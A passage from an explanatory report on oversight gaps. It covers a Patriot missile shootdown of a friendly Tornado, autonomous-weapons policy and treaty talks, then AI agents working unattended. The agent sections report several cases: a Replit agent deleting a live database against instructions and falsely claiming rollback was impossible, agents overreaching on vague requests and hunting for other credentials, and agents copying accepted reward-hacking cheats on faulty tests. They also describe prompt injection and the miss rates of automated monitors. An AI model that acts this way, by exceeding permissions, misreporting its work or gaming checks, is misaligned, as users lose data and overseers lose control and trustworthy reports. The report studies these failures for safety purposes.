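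Poor coordination also weakened the integrity check. The battery was using only one IFF mode, the encrypted Mode 4. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery didn't have the Mode 1 codes, possibly because its connections were so poor. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, the codes might not have saved this aircraft. A power failure most likely stopped its IFF from responding, and if that failure affected every mode, the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

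The crew of the Tornado, ZG710, could not tell that anything was wrong. The groundcrew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during its mission, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew who thought theirs was working would have had no reason to use them.

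### What a missing reply is worth

Silence from an aircraft is evidence that it is hostile, but how strong that evidence is depends on how many friendly aircraft are also silent. Suppose a battery's radar picks up 1,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and its software flags 99% of missiles and 1% of aircraft as missiles. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For each missile, the software then flags 10 aircraft on average. The chance that a flagged track is a missile is

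0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = 9%.

Most of the alarms are false because missiles are so rare.

The crew now challenges every flagged track. A missile never replies. If 2% of friendly aircraft don't reply either, and a faulty IFF doesn't make an aircraft any likelier to be flagged, only 0.2 of the 10 flagged aircraft stay silent. The chance that a flagged, silent track is a missile is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.2) = 83%.

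If a fault silences every friendly aircraft, the challenge eliminates none of them, and the chance stays at 9%.

| Share of friendly aircraft that are silent | Chance that a flagged, silent track is a missile |
|---|---|
| 2% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

The radar display looks the same in all four cases. A crew who learned in training that IFF rarely fails will go on treating a missing reply as strong evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, even after a bad batch of codes has stopped half the air force from replying. They could discover the problem by comparing observations with other batteries, but that is difficult without a data link.

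A crew can also easily count a missing IFF reply twice. The Patriot's software already used the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying a track as a missile, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. A crew who saw the missile symbol and then noticed that the track had not replied might have thought they had two separate pieces of evidence. In the example, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50. Applying that factor a second time would raise the crew's estimate from 83% to 99.6% without any new information.

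Firing can be the right decision and still kill friendly aircrew. If there is an 83% chance that the target is a missile, a crew should fire unless they consider losing a friendly aircraft about five times worse than a missile hitting the battery. If the chance is 9%, they should fire only if they consider the hit on the battery about ten times worse than losing the aircraft. ZG710's fault seems to have affected that one aircraft, not the whole fleet, so the 83% case is the closer comparison. In that case, about one in six shots would be at a friendly aircraft.

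### What might have saved the aircraft

The inquiry thought that the Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If tighter criteria flagged only 0.1% of aircraft but caught 95% of missiles instead of 99%, a flagged, silent track would be a missile 98% of the time, and a tenth as many friendly aircraft would be at risk. Missing more missiles in order to endanger fewer friendly aircraft is an attractive trade if the enemy has few such missiles. With only one missile for every 10,000 friendly aircraft, a flagged, silent track would be a missile only a third of the time under the original criteria.

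Waiting would probably have worked too. According to the inquiry, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. The crew's training encouraged them not to wait. To weigh a general rule of waiting, suppose that the battery encounters 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles, so that two aircraft are flagged and silent. A 20-second pause clears one of the two but reduces the chance of stopping a real missile from 95% to 90%. If every shot at an aircraft hits, the pause saves one aircraft and lets through, on average, about half a missile more. That is worthwhile unless a hit on the battery is at least twice as bad as losing an aircraft.

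The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended an IFF challenge between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the cockpit warning to cover every way the system could fail. In the example, a check that caught nine faults in ten would reduce the silent share from 2% to 0.2%. It would also alert the pilots to the fault, so they could follow the procedures for flying without IFF. They would then have minutes or hours to deal with the problem. Once the Tornado was descending towards the battery, the people who had to act had one minute and the least information.

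### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on weapons that can choose targets themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft.

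By this definition, the Patriot that shot down ZG710 was probably working semi-autonomously, since the crew chose to engage that track. But their choice depended largely on the software's label. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Tornado case gives that argument some support, because a rule based only on who launched the missile would not have covered the software's overly broad criteria.

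The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This is close to a train's expiring permission to move, although the directive sets no figures for the timeframe or area.

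It contains no separate rule for a lost link, but it lists "communications degradation" and jamming as possible causes of failure, and designers must reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended engagements. Under the rule on time and area, a weapon that is out of contact has to stop once it reaches its limits, because it can't get further input. Before then, the text doesn't require it to stop merely because the link has gone.

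The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the previous version, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version drops this explicit requirement, but a drone that switches to choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. A weapon with such a mode normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

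The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers, and points out that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

Under a standing exemption, a defensive weapon doesn't need the senior review if an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed installation or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and it targets only materiel (equipment as opposed to people). A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at incoming missiles would presumably qualify. The exemption is reasonable enough, because holding fire isn't safe for people under missile attack and a minute is too short to consult anyone. But it depends on what the weapon is *intended* to target. If the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, the aircraft is wrongly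 placed in the exempt category.

The directive requires that operators of such a system be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Patriot crew were present, trained and in control of the launcher, so they could have held fire, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. The definition covers only the link between a weapon and its operator, not the operator's link to everyone else.

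### Why jamming favours targeting on board

The operator of a remotely controlled armed drone needs the link most in the last part of the flight, when the target may move or a bystander may walk into view. Defenders also have the most reason to jam the link then, so some weapons makers build in autonomy that can take over if it fails. In Ukraine, where both armies jam drones heavily, some drones instead trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable limits where the drone can go but keeps a person in control, so jamming doesn't make onboard targeting inevitable.

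Losing contact creates a strong temptation to let weapons choose their own targets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts off 60 of them. If those 60 abandon their attacks, only the other 40 can reach a target. If they instead find targets on their own and pick the right one 90% of the time, 54 more attacks succeed and six hit something or someone else. A commander who counts successful attacks sees the total rise from 40 to 94. No operator could have stopped the six mistaken attacks, because those drones were cut off.

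An attacking drone can usually hold fire, an option the Patriot crew lacked. Holding fire may mean losing the target, and perhaps the drone, but it doesn't necessarily lead to deaths on the drone's own side. This makes "don't fire without contact" a much more reasonable default for attack than for self-defence. The argument is weaker if the target is about to fire on friendly troops, because holding fire can then get them killed.

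The risk also depends on what the drone does on its own. If an operator has already picked out a particular vehicle and the drone only completes the attack, the remaining risk is that the situation changes in the last few seconds. If the drone searches for a new target, it must also determine what counts as one. The directive treats homing weapons of the first kind as semi-autonomous, provided operators use them in a way that makes the weapons likely to find only the chosen targets.

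*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how the risk grows when the recognition software is opaque, meaning that not even its developers can trace how it reaches a result. In its example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. If the system only advises, a human can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing. If the same software controls a weapon beyond the range of its operator's link, nobody may be able to stop the attack. Users may not know which mistakes to expect, so they can't easily write limits to prevent them.

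Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers with good character, practical judgement and enough knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it, because they notice morally important features of a situation that no rulebook lists. They also accept that a human in the loop may lack the understanding, speed or frame of mind to intervene. The Tornado case suggests that good judgement also needs enough information and time. The Patriot crew had little information and a minute to decide, and they had been trained to trust the machine. The operator of a drone that may lose its link has to judge before launch what the situation will be after contact ends.

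Limits on time and area make that judgement more manageable. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and is allowed to search for three minutes after losing contact can travel 5 kilometres, so it could strike anywhere within about 79 square kilometres. If it is allowed 30 minutes, it can travel 50 kilometres, and the area the operator has to know about grows a hundredfold, to about 7,850 square kilometres. A separate limit on area prevents this growth, but an enemy who jams the control link may well also jam or falsify satellite navigation. A time limit is more robust because it needs only a working clock on board.

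### A rewrite of the US rules

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the policy requires.

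The memorandum justifies yearly reviews by citing the rapid progress of AI. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the danger to American, allied and partner forces. He asked what would reduce that danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would be especially concerning for weapons meant to work without a communications link, because testers would have less time to find errors like the Patriot's broad criteria before operators lose the ability to intervene.

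Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo that sets out the next steps.

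### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on binding rules. International forums also have no agreed definition of such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The convention's latest review conference ended on November 21, 2026.

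At talks early in the year, according to Reaching Critical Will, one delegation called for a ban on weapon systems that are unpredictable or don't allow meaningful human control. A ban on systems without meaningful human control could cover a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing its communications link, depending on whether limits set before launch count as such control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

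A larger group wants binding regulation, which could include some prohibitions. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most participating governments think the existing laws of war were not made for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a news summary according to which nearly 100 countries spoke in favour, which slightly overstates the support if some of the 98 were only open to negotiating.

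Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions. Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, whatever the weapon. Supporters of new rules would reply that this requirement defines the result a commander must achieve, but not how long a weapon may search for targets once nobody can call it back.

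The wording of the final mandate shows how the consensus rule worked. Løvold (2026) describes the negotiations in detail, from a pro-treaty point of view, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

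A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The same experts had just finished three years of work. They adopted their report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down.

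Because the convention works by consensus, any state can block a treaty by withholding its consent. The existing law then stays in place by default, which suits states that think it is sufficient. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then adopt a treaty without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

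## AI agents working while nobody watches

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses roughly this definition. Typically a language model picks an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. Unlike a jammed drone, an agent usually has a working connection to its user, but the user may be asleep or busy, and the user controls how long the contact gap lasts.

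Most agents also have no decision deadline. A paused programming agent does no harm unless it stopped halfway through a change to a live system, so its safe state is usually to stop. But stopping loses working time, which users have strong reasons to avoid.

### How long agents run alone

Anthropic timed each turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were also choosing to leave the agent alone for longer.

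Those figures predate a change in how Claude Code handles approvals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Some companies leave agents running overnight. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, research agents have finished code ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

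At OpenAI, agents work more hours than the researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. A November follow-up put the October average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of activity a day, so a researcher who spent eight hours watching one agent at a time would see less than a fifth of it.

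The agents often fail when left alone. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without anyone stepping in in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Results vary widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

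### Approving actions singly, in bulk or not at all

A Claude Code user can approve each command, write rules that approve a whole class of commands, or switch off the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

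Users loosen control as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for the sessions people watched but doesn't apply to those that ran unattended.

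Requiring users to approve every command may not protect them much. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. The 97% alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

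Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used a model to predict this kind of decline, and the experiment with real people supports that prediction.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so having a tired human review what the check let through would have raised the total to 943.

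These results shorten the time an agent should wait for a human. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of error, it was worth waiting up to ten minutes for a perfect reviewer. The limit falls to about 80 seconds for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, and to 30 seconds for one who catches 5%. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. But users were ready to reject plans, which suggests that people give more attention to a few larger questions than to hundreds of small ones.

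Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check's two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action that could do real damage, and a slower one reviews any the first one flags. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those to persuade them to approve an action.

| | Harmless actions blocked (false rejections) | Unauthorised actions allowed (missed faults) |
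|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both filters | 0.4% | 17% |

The second filter removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more unauthorised actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

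### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it finishes 1,000 steps without an error is

0.999^1000 = 37%.

If a reviewer checks only the finished work, catches every error and makes the agent start again each time, a clean run takes about 2,700 steps on average. With a check every 100 steps, each stretch is clean 90% of the time and the agent redoes only the stretches that went wrong, so the total falls to about 1,100 steps. Checking every ten steps would reduce the total to about 1,010, but would take roughly 100 checks instead of 11. At five minutes per check, the reviewer would need more than eight hours to save the agent fewer than 100 steps.

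The benefit depends heavily on how many of the bad stretches the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half, the finished run is clean 60% of the time. At 13.6%, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, it is clean 42% of the time, barely better than with no checks.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of the independence assumption. If agents failed at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. Agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take about three hours, so they should succeed at 21% of tasks that take about six. The measured rate was 35%. In the March figures, the success rate was also higher than expected, at 13% rather than 5%. Agents find and fix some of their own errors, which would explain the difference, but researchers may also delegate only the long tasks that look easy.

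Errors can also make later errors more likely or more serious. An agent that misreads the request at step 1 can carry out the next 999 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. A reviewer at step 100 can catch this only by comparing the work with the original request, not just with the agent's plan. People still make many such corrections. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

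### Actions that nobody authorised

Redoing a stretch of work also assumes that someone can undo it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's public account, he had told the agent not to make further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

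The instruction to change nothing existed only as text in the conversation, and no software enforced it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompts are not enforceable constraints, and that a system needs more explicit limits the more autonomy it has. The paper is conceptual and tests no agents, but the deletion fits its argument well. The false report about the rollback could also have led a user who relied on it to give up on recoverable data.

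In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended. Anthropic's internal incident log contains similar cases. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code, it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. A third agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. These cases illustrate how such mistakes arise, but the log doesn't measure how often they happen.

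Sometimes the agent understands the request but is wrong about where it is acting. Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test copy as a separate cause of dangerous actions, and its log includes attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. The same command works in both places, and the only visible difference may be a name or an address. Telling an agent to be careful with live data doesn't help if it has concluded that the data isn't live. Separate credentials protect the production database because an agent that holds only the test password can't change it. After Lemkin's loss, Replit announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

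Outside observers have trouble with this distinction too. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But it relied on its own model to classify the actions, couldn't determine whether the financial trades were ever executed, and believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. If the 0.8% is right and applies evenly, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

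An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file so that the agent treats them as commands from its user. This is called prompt injection. Claude Code scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a comparable automated reviewer. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the current defences.

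### Deciding when to ask

Agents can reduce these risks by asking before they act. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval account for 11%. This suggests that the agent can detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

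Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a rule for when to ask for help, with a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model planned the robot's actions, and when an instruction left more than one plausible choice, the robot asked a person. For example, it might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and find both a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language models in that study are long obsolete, but the rule works with any model that can rate its options.

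Suppose a team has 99 past requests and knows the right action for each. The model divides a total confidence of 1 among the possible actions, and each request gets the score

score = 1 − confidence in the right action.

The team sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For *n* cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up to a whole number. With 99 cases, that is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70 (an invented value, like the confidences below), the agent handles a new request by keeping every action that would score 0.70 or less, which means a confidence of at least 0.30.

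If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, the model might assign a confidence of 0.60 to deleting the copies on the user's own machine, 0.35 to deleting the shared ones as well, and 0.05 to something else. Two actions reach the threshold of 0.30, so the agent asks before acting. If the request is to fix a typo and one action has a confidence of 0.96, only that action reaches the threshold and the agent goes ahead. The agent also asks if no action reaches the threshold.

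If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action is in the set. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces a looser threshold, and therefore larger sets and more questions.

However, the 90% applies to all requests together, including those where the agent asks. If the agent acts alone on 60 of 100 requests and asks about the other 40, all ten misses could fall among the 60, and it would then be right only 83% of the time when acting alone. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time. An agent that makes ten independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

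To have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, an agent would need about a 99.99% chance of success at each step, and setting a threshold for that per-step target takes at least 9,999 past cases. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences of actions. This removes the need for such an extreme target, but someone has to check an entire run for each calibration case.

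The guarantee weakens if the new requests differ from the old ones. Suppose the team collected its 99 cases from small test projects and then lets the agent work on a large live system, where the right action scores above 0.70 a quarter of the time. The set now contains the right action only 75% of the time. The agent can't detect the drop, because its sets may be as small as before. HAKUTO-R had the same kind of problem when it flew over a crater rim with a rejection rule designed for a plain. An attacker who uses prompt injection creates this mismatch deliberately by picking a case unlike those in the calibration set.

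Later work addressed both the number of questions and the changing conditions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) reduced needless questions by giving the model worked examples of sound reasoning about ambiguous requests. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Michelle Zhao and colleagues, 2024) let a robot adjust its threshold from feedback during use, even if feedback arrives only some of the time. In a simple version, the threshold rises by 0.045 after each miss and falls by 0.005 after each success, so it settles where one decision in ten is a miss. This guarantee covers the long-run average, so a run of misses can still occur before the threshold has risen enough, and an agent that works all night without feedback can't adjust its threshold at all.

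Even a sound rule for when agents should ask questions only helps if someone is available to answer. A user running four agents may have four questions waiting, a smaller version of the queue that formed for Waymo's assistants in San Francisco.

### What each limit costs

Limits enforced by software work whether or not the agent recognises that it should ask.

| Limit | What it restricts | Main cost |
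|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The systems and data the agent can reach | Setup work, and stops whenever the agent lacks access |
| Spending cap | How much the agent can do | Useful work cut off before it is finished |
| Reversible workspace | How long the damage lasts | Extra configuration for each new tool |
| Refusal without approval | Risky actions while the user is away | Hours of lost work after a false alarm |

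Narrow permissions would have prevented the Replit deletion by denying the agent the password for the live database. Zhao and colleagues recommend separating permission to read from permission to make changes, because the software that supplies evidence about a fault can often also alter the service. Narrow permissions can also interrupt work, and 12% of Claude Code's stops are requests for missing credentials or access. An agent may find and use other credentials if they are within reach, as one in Anthropic's log tried to do.

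A spending cap can stop an agent that repeats the same failing step all night, but the right limit is hard to choose. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices in October, and the heaviest use reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. A $2,400 cap would interrupt the agents of about half the researchers. A $23,000 cap would let a typical researcher's agents waste almost ten times what they normally spend. Neither cap would stop an agent from deleting a database, because that costs almost nothing.

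In a reversible workspace, someone can undo an agent's mistakes by restoring an earlier version, although nobody can recall a sent email or a leaked password. Because file edits can be undone, auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without any check. A sandbox is a stricter workspace that isolates the agent from the network and the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration and many tasks need the network.

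Tighter isolation can disrupt work across a whole company. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the isolated workspaces it used for training, and reinforcement-learning work fell sharply while teams adapted. In August it confined its Astra models to higher-security environments. Their share of computing fell by a further 59.2% within a week, but OpenAI reports that increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction mostly moved work to models it didn't cover, so it disrupted work and reduced total activity less than the 59.2% drop suggests.

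When nobody answers, the natural default is to refuse. If auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, or ends the run if it is unattended. False alarms count toward these limits, so if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a faultless run reaches 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, or after about 235 with the fast filter alone.

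Ending the run isn't always safe. An agent that stops after moving half the records in a live database may leave the application unable to use either half. Such a change needs either the user's approval before they leave or a way to undo all of it if the agent can't finish.

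## Groups of AI agents that cannot check one another

An agent working alone can at least compare its results with what its user asked for, but an agent in a group often has only another agent's account of the work. Messages between agents usually arrive within seconds, so the gap in communication is between the whole group and the people responsible for it.

Some groups have a coordinator that splits a job into parts, hands them out and collects the results. In others, each agent reads what the rest have stored in a shared record, such as a code repository, and continues from there. If an agent runs out of budget, a new one may take over with only the previous agent's notes.

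Suppose one agent checks a customer list and writes "no duplicates found", and a second agent uses the list to calculate sales per customer. The second agent can't tell from the message whether the first checked every row, only the first thousand, or none. A digital signature would prove who wrote the message but not whether it was true. The second agent could repeat the check, but a group that repeats everything loses the benefit of dividing the work. Suppose 20 agents each spend an hour on one result, and checking a result takes half an hour. Checking each result once adds 10 hours to the original 20, while having every agent check every other agent's result adds 190. Agents therefore tend to rely on labels such as "accepted", which often come from an automatic test.

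### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests what happens when such a label is wrong. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered their designs and predictions. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

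Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, the label on that work in the record, and whether anyone had posted a warning.

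Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

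Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the teams produced the cheats themselves, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead the next to cheat. The effect was still very large in a later experiment, in which Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%.

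Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record (34%) still cheated. One likely reason is that honest code always failed the faulty test, while the rejected entry showed code that would pass it.

The table compares several changes, all tested on GPT-5.6 Luna. The starting rates differ because the experiments used different records.

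| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Where the warning appeared also mattered, as an honest agent's note inside the record made almost no difference.

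Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agents therefore removes most of the carry-over, at least in this setting.

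### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no submission carried a label. On one of the two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

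The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 live agents in a network, but 11% cheated in the first round after it cheated. A follow-up experiment suggests another cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although nobody had shown them a cheat.

None of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem cheated, even though their networks also had a planted cheater. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task. If the 2% figure includes these agents, part of the gap between 2% and 44% is due to the problem rather than the neighbours.

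Vaid controlled what the record contained in most of the experiments, so the results are good evidence that seeing a cheat and its label causes agents to copy it on this kind of task. The experiments can't show how often a first cheat arises in real groups, because Vaid planted most of the first cheats, or whether other kinds of misconduct spread the same way. Every task was a programming problem that agents could not solve honestly, so the temptation to cheat was unusually strong.

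About 80% of the agents ran on the same model, and five of the six models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

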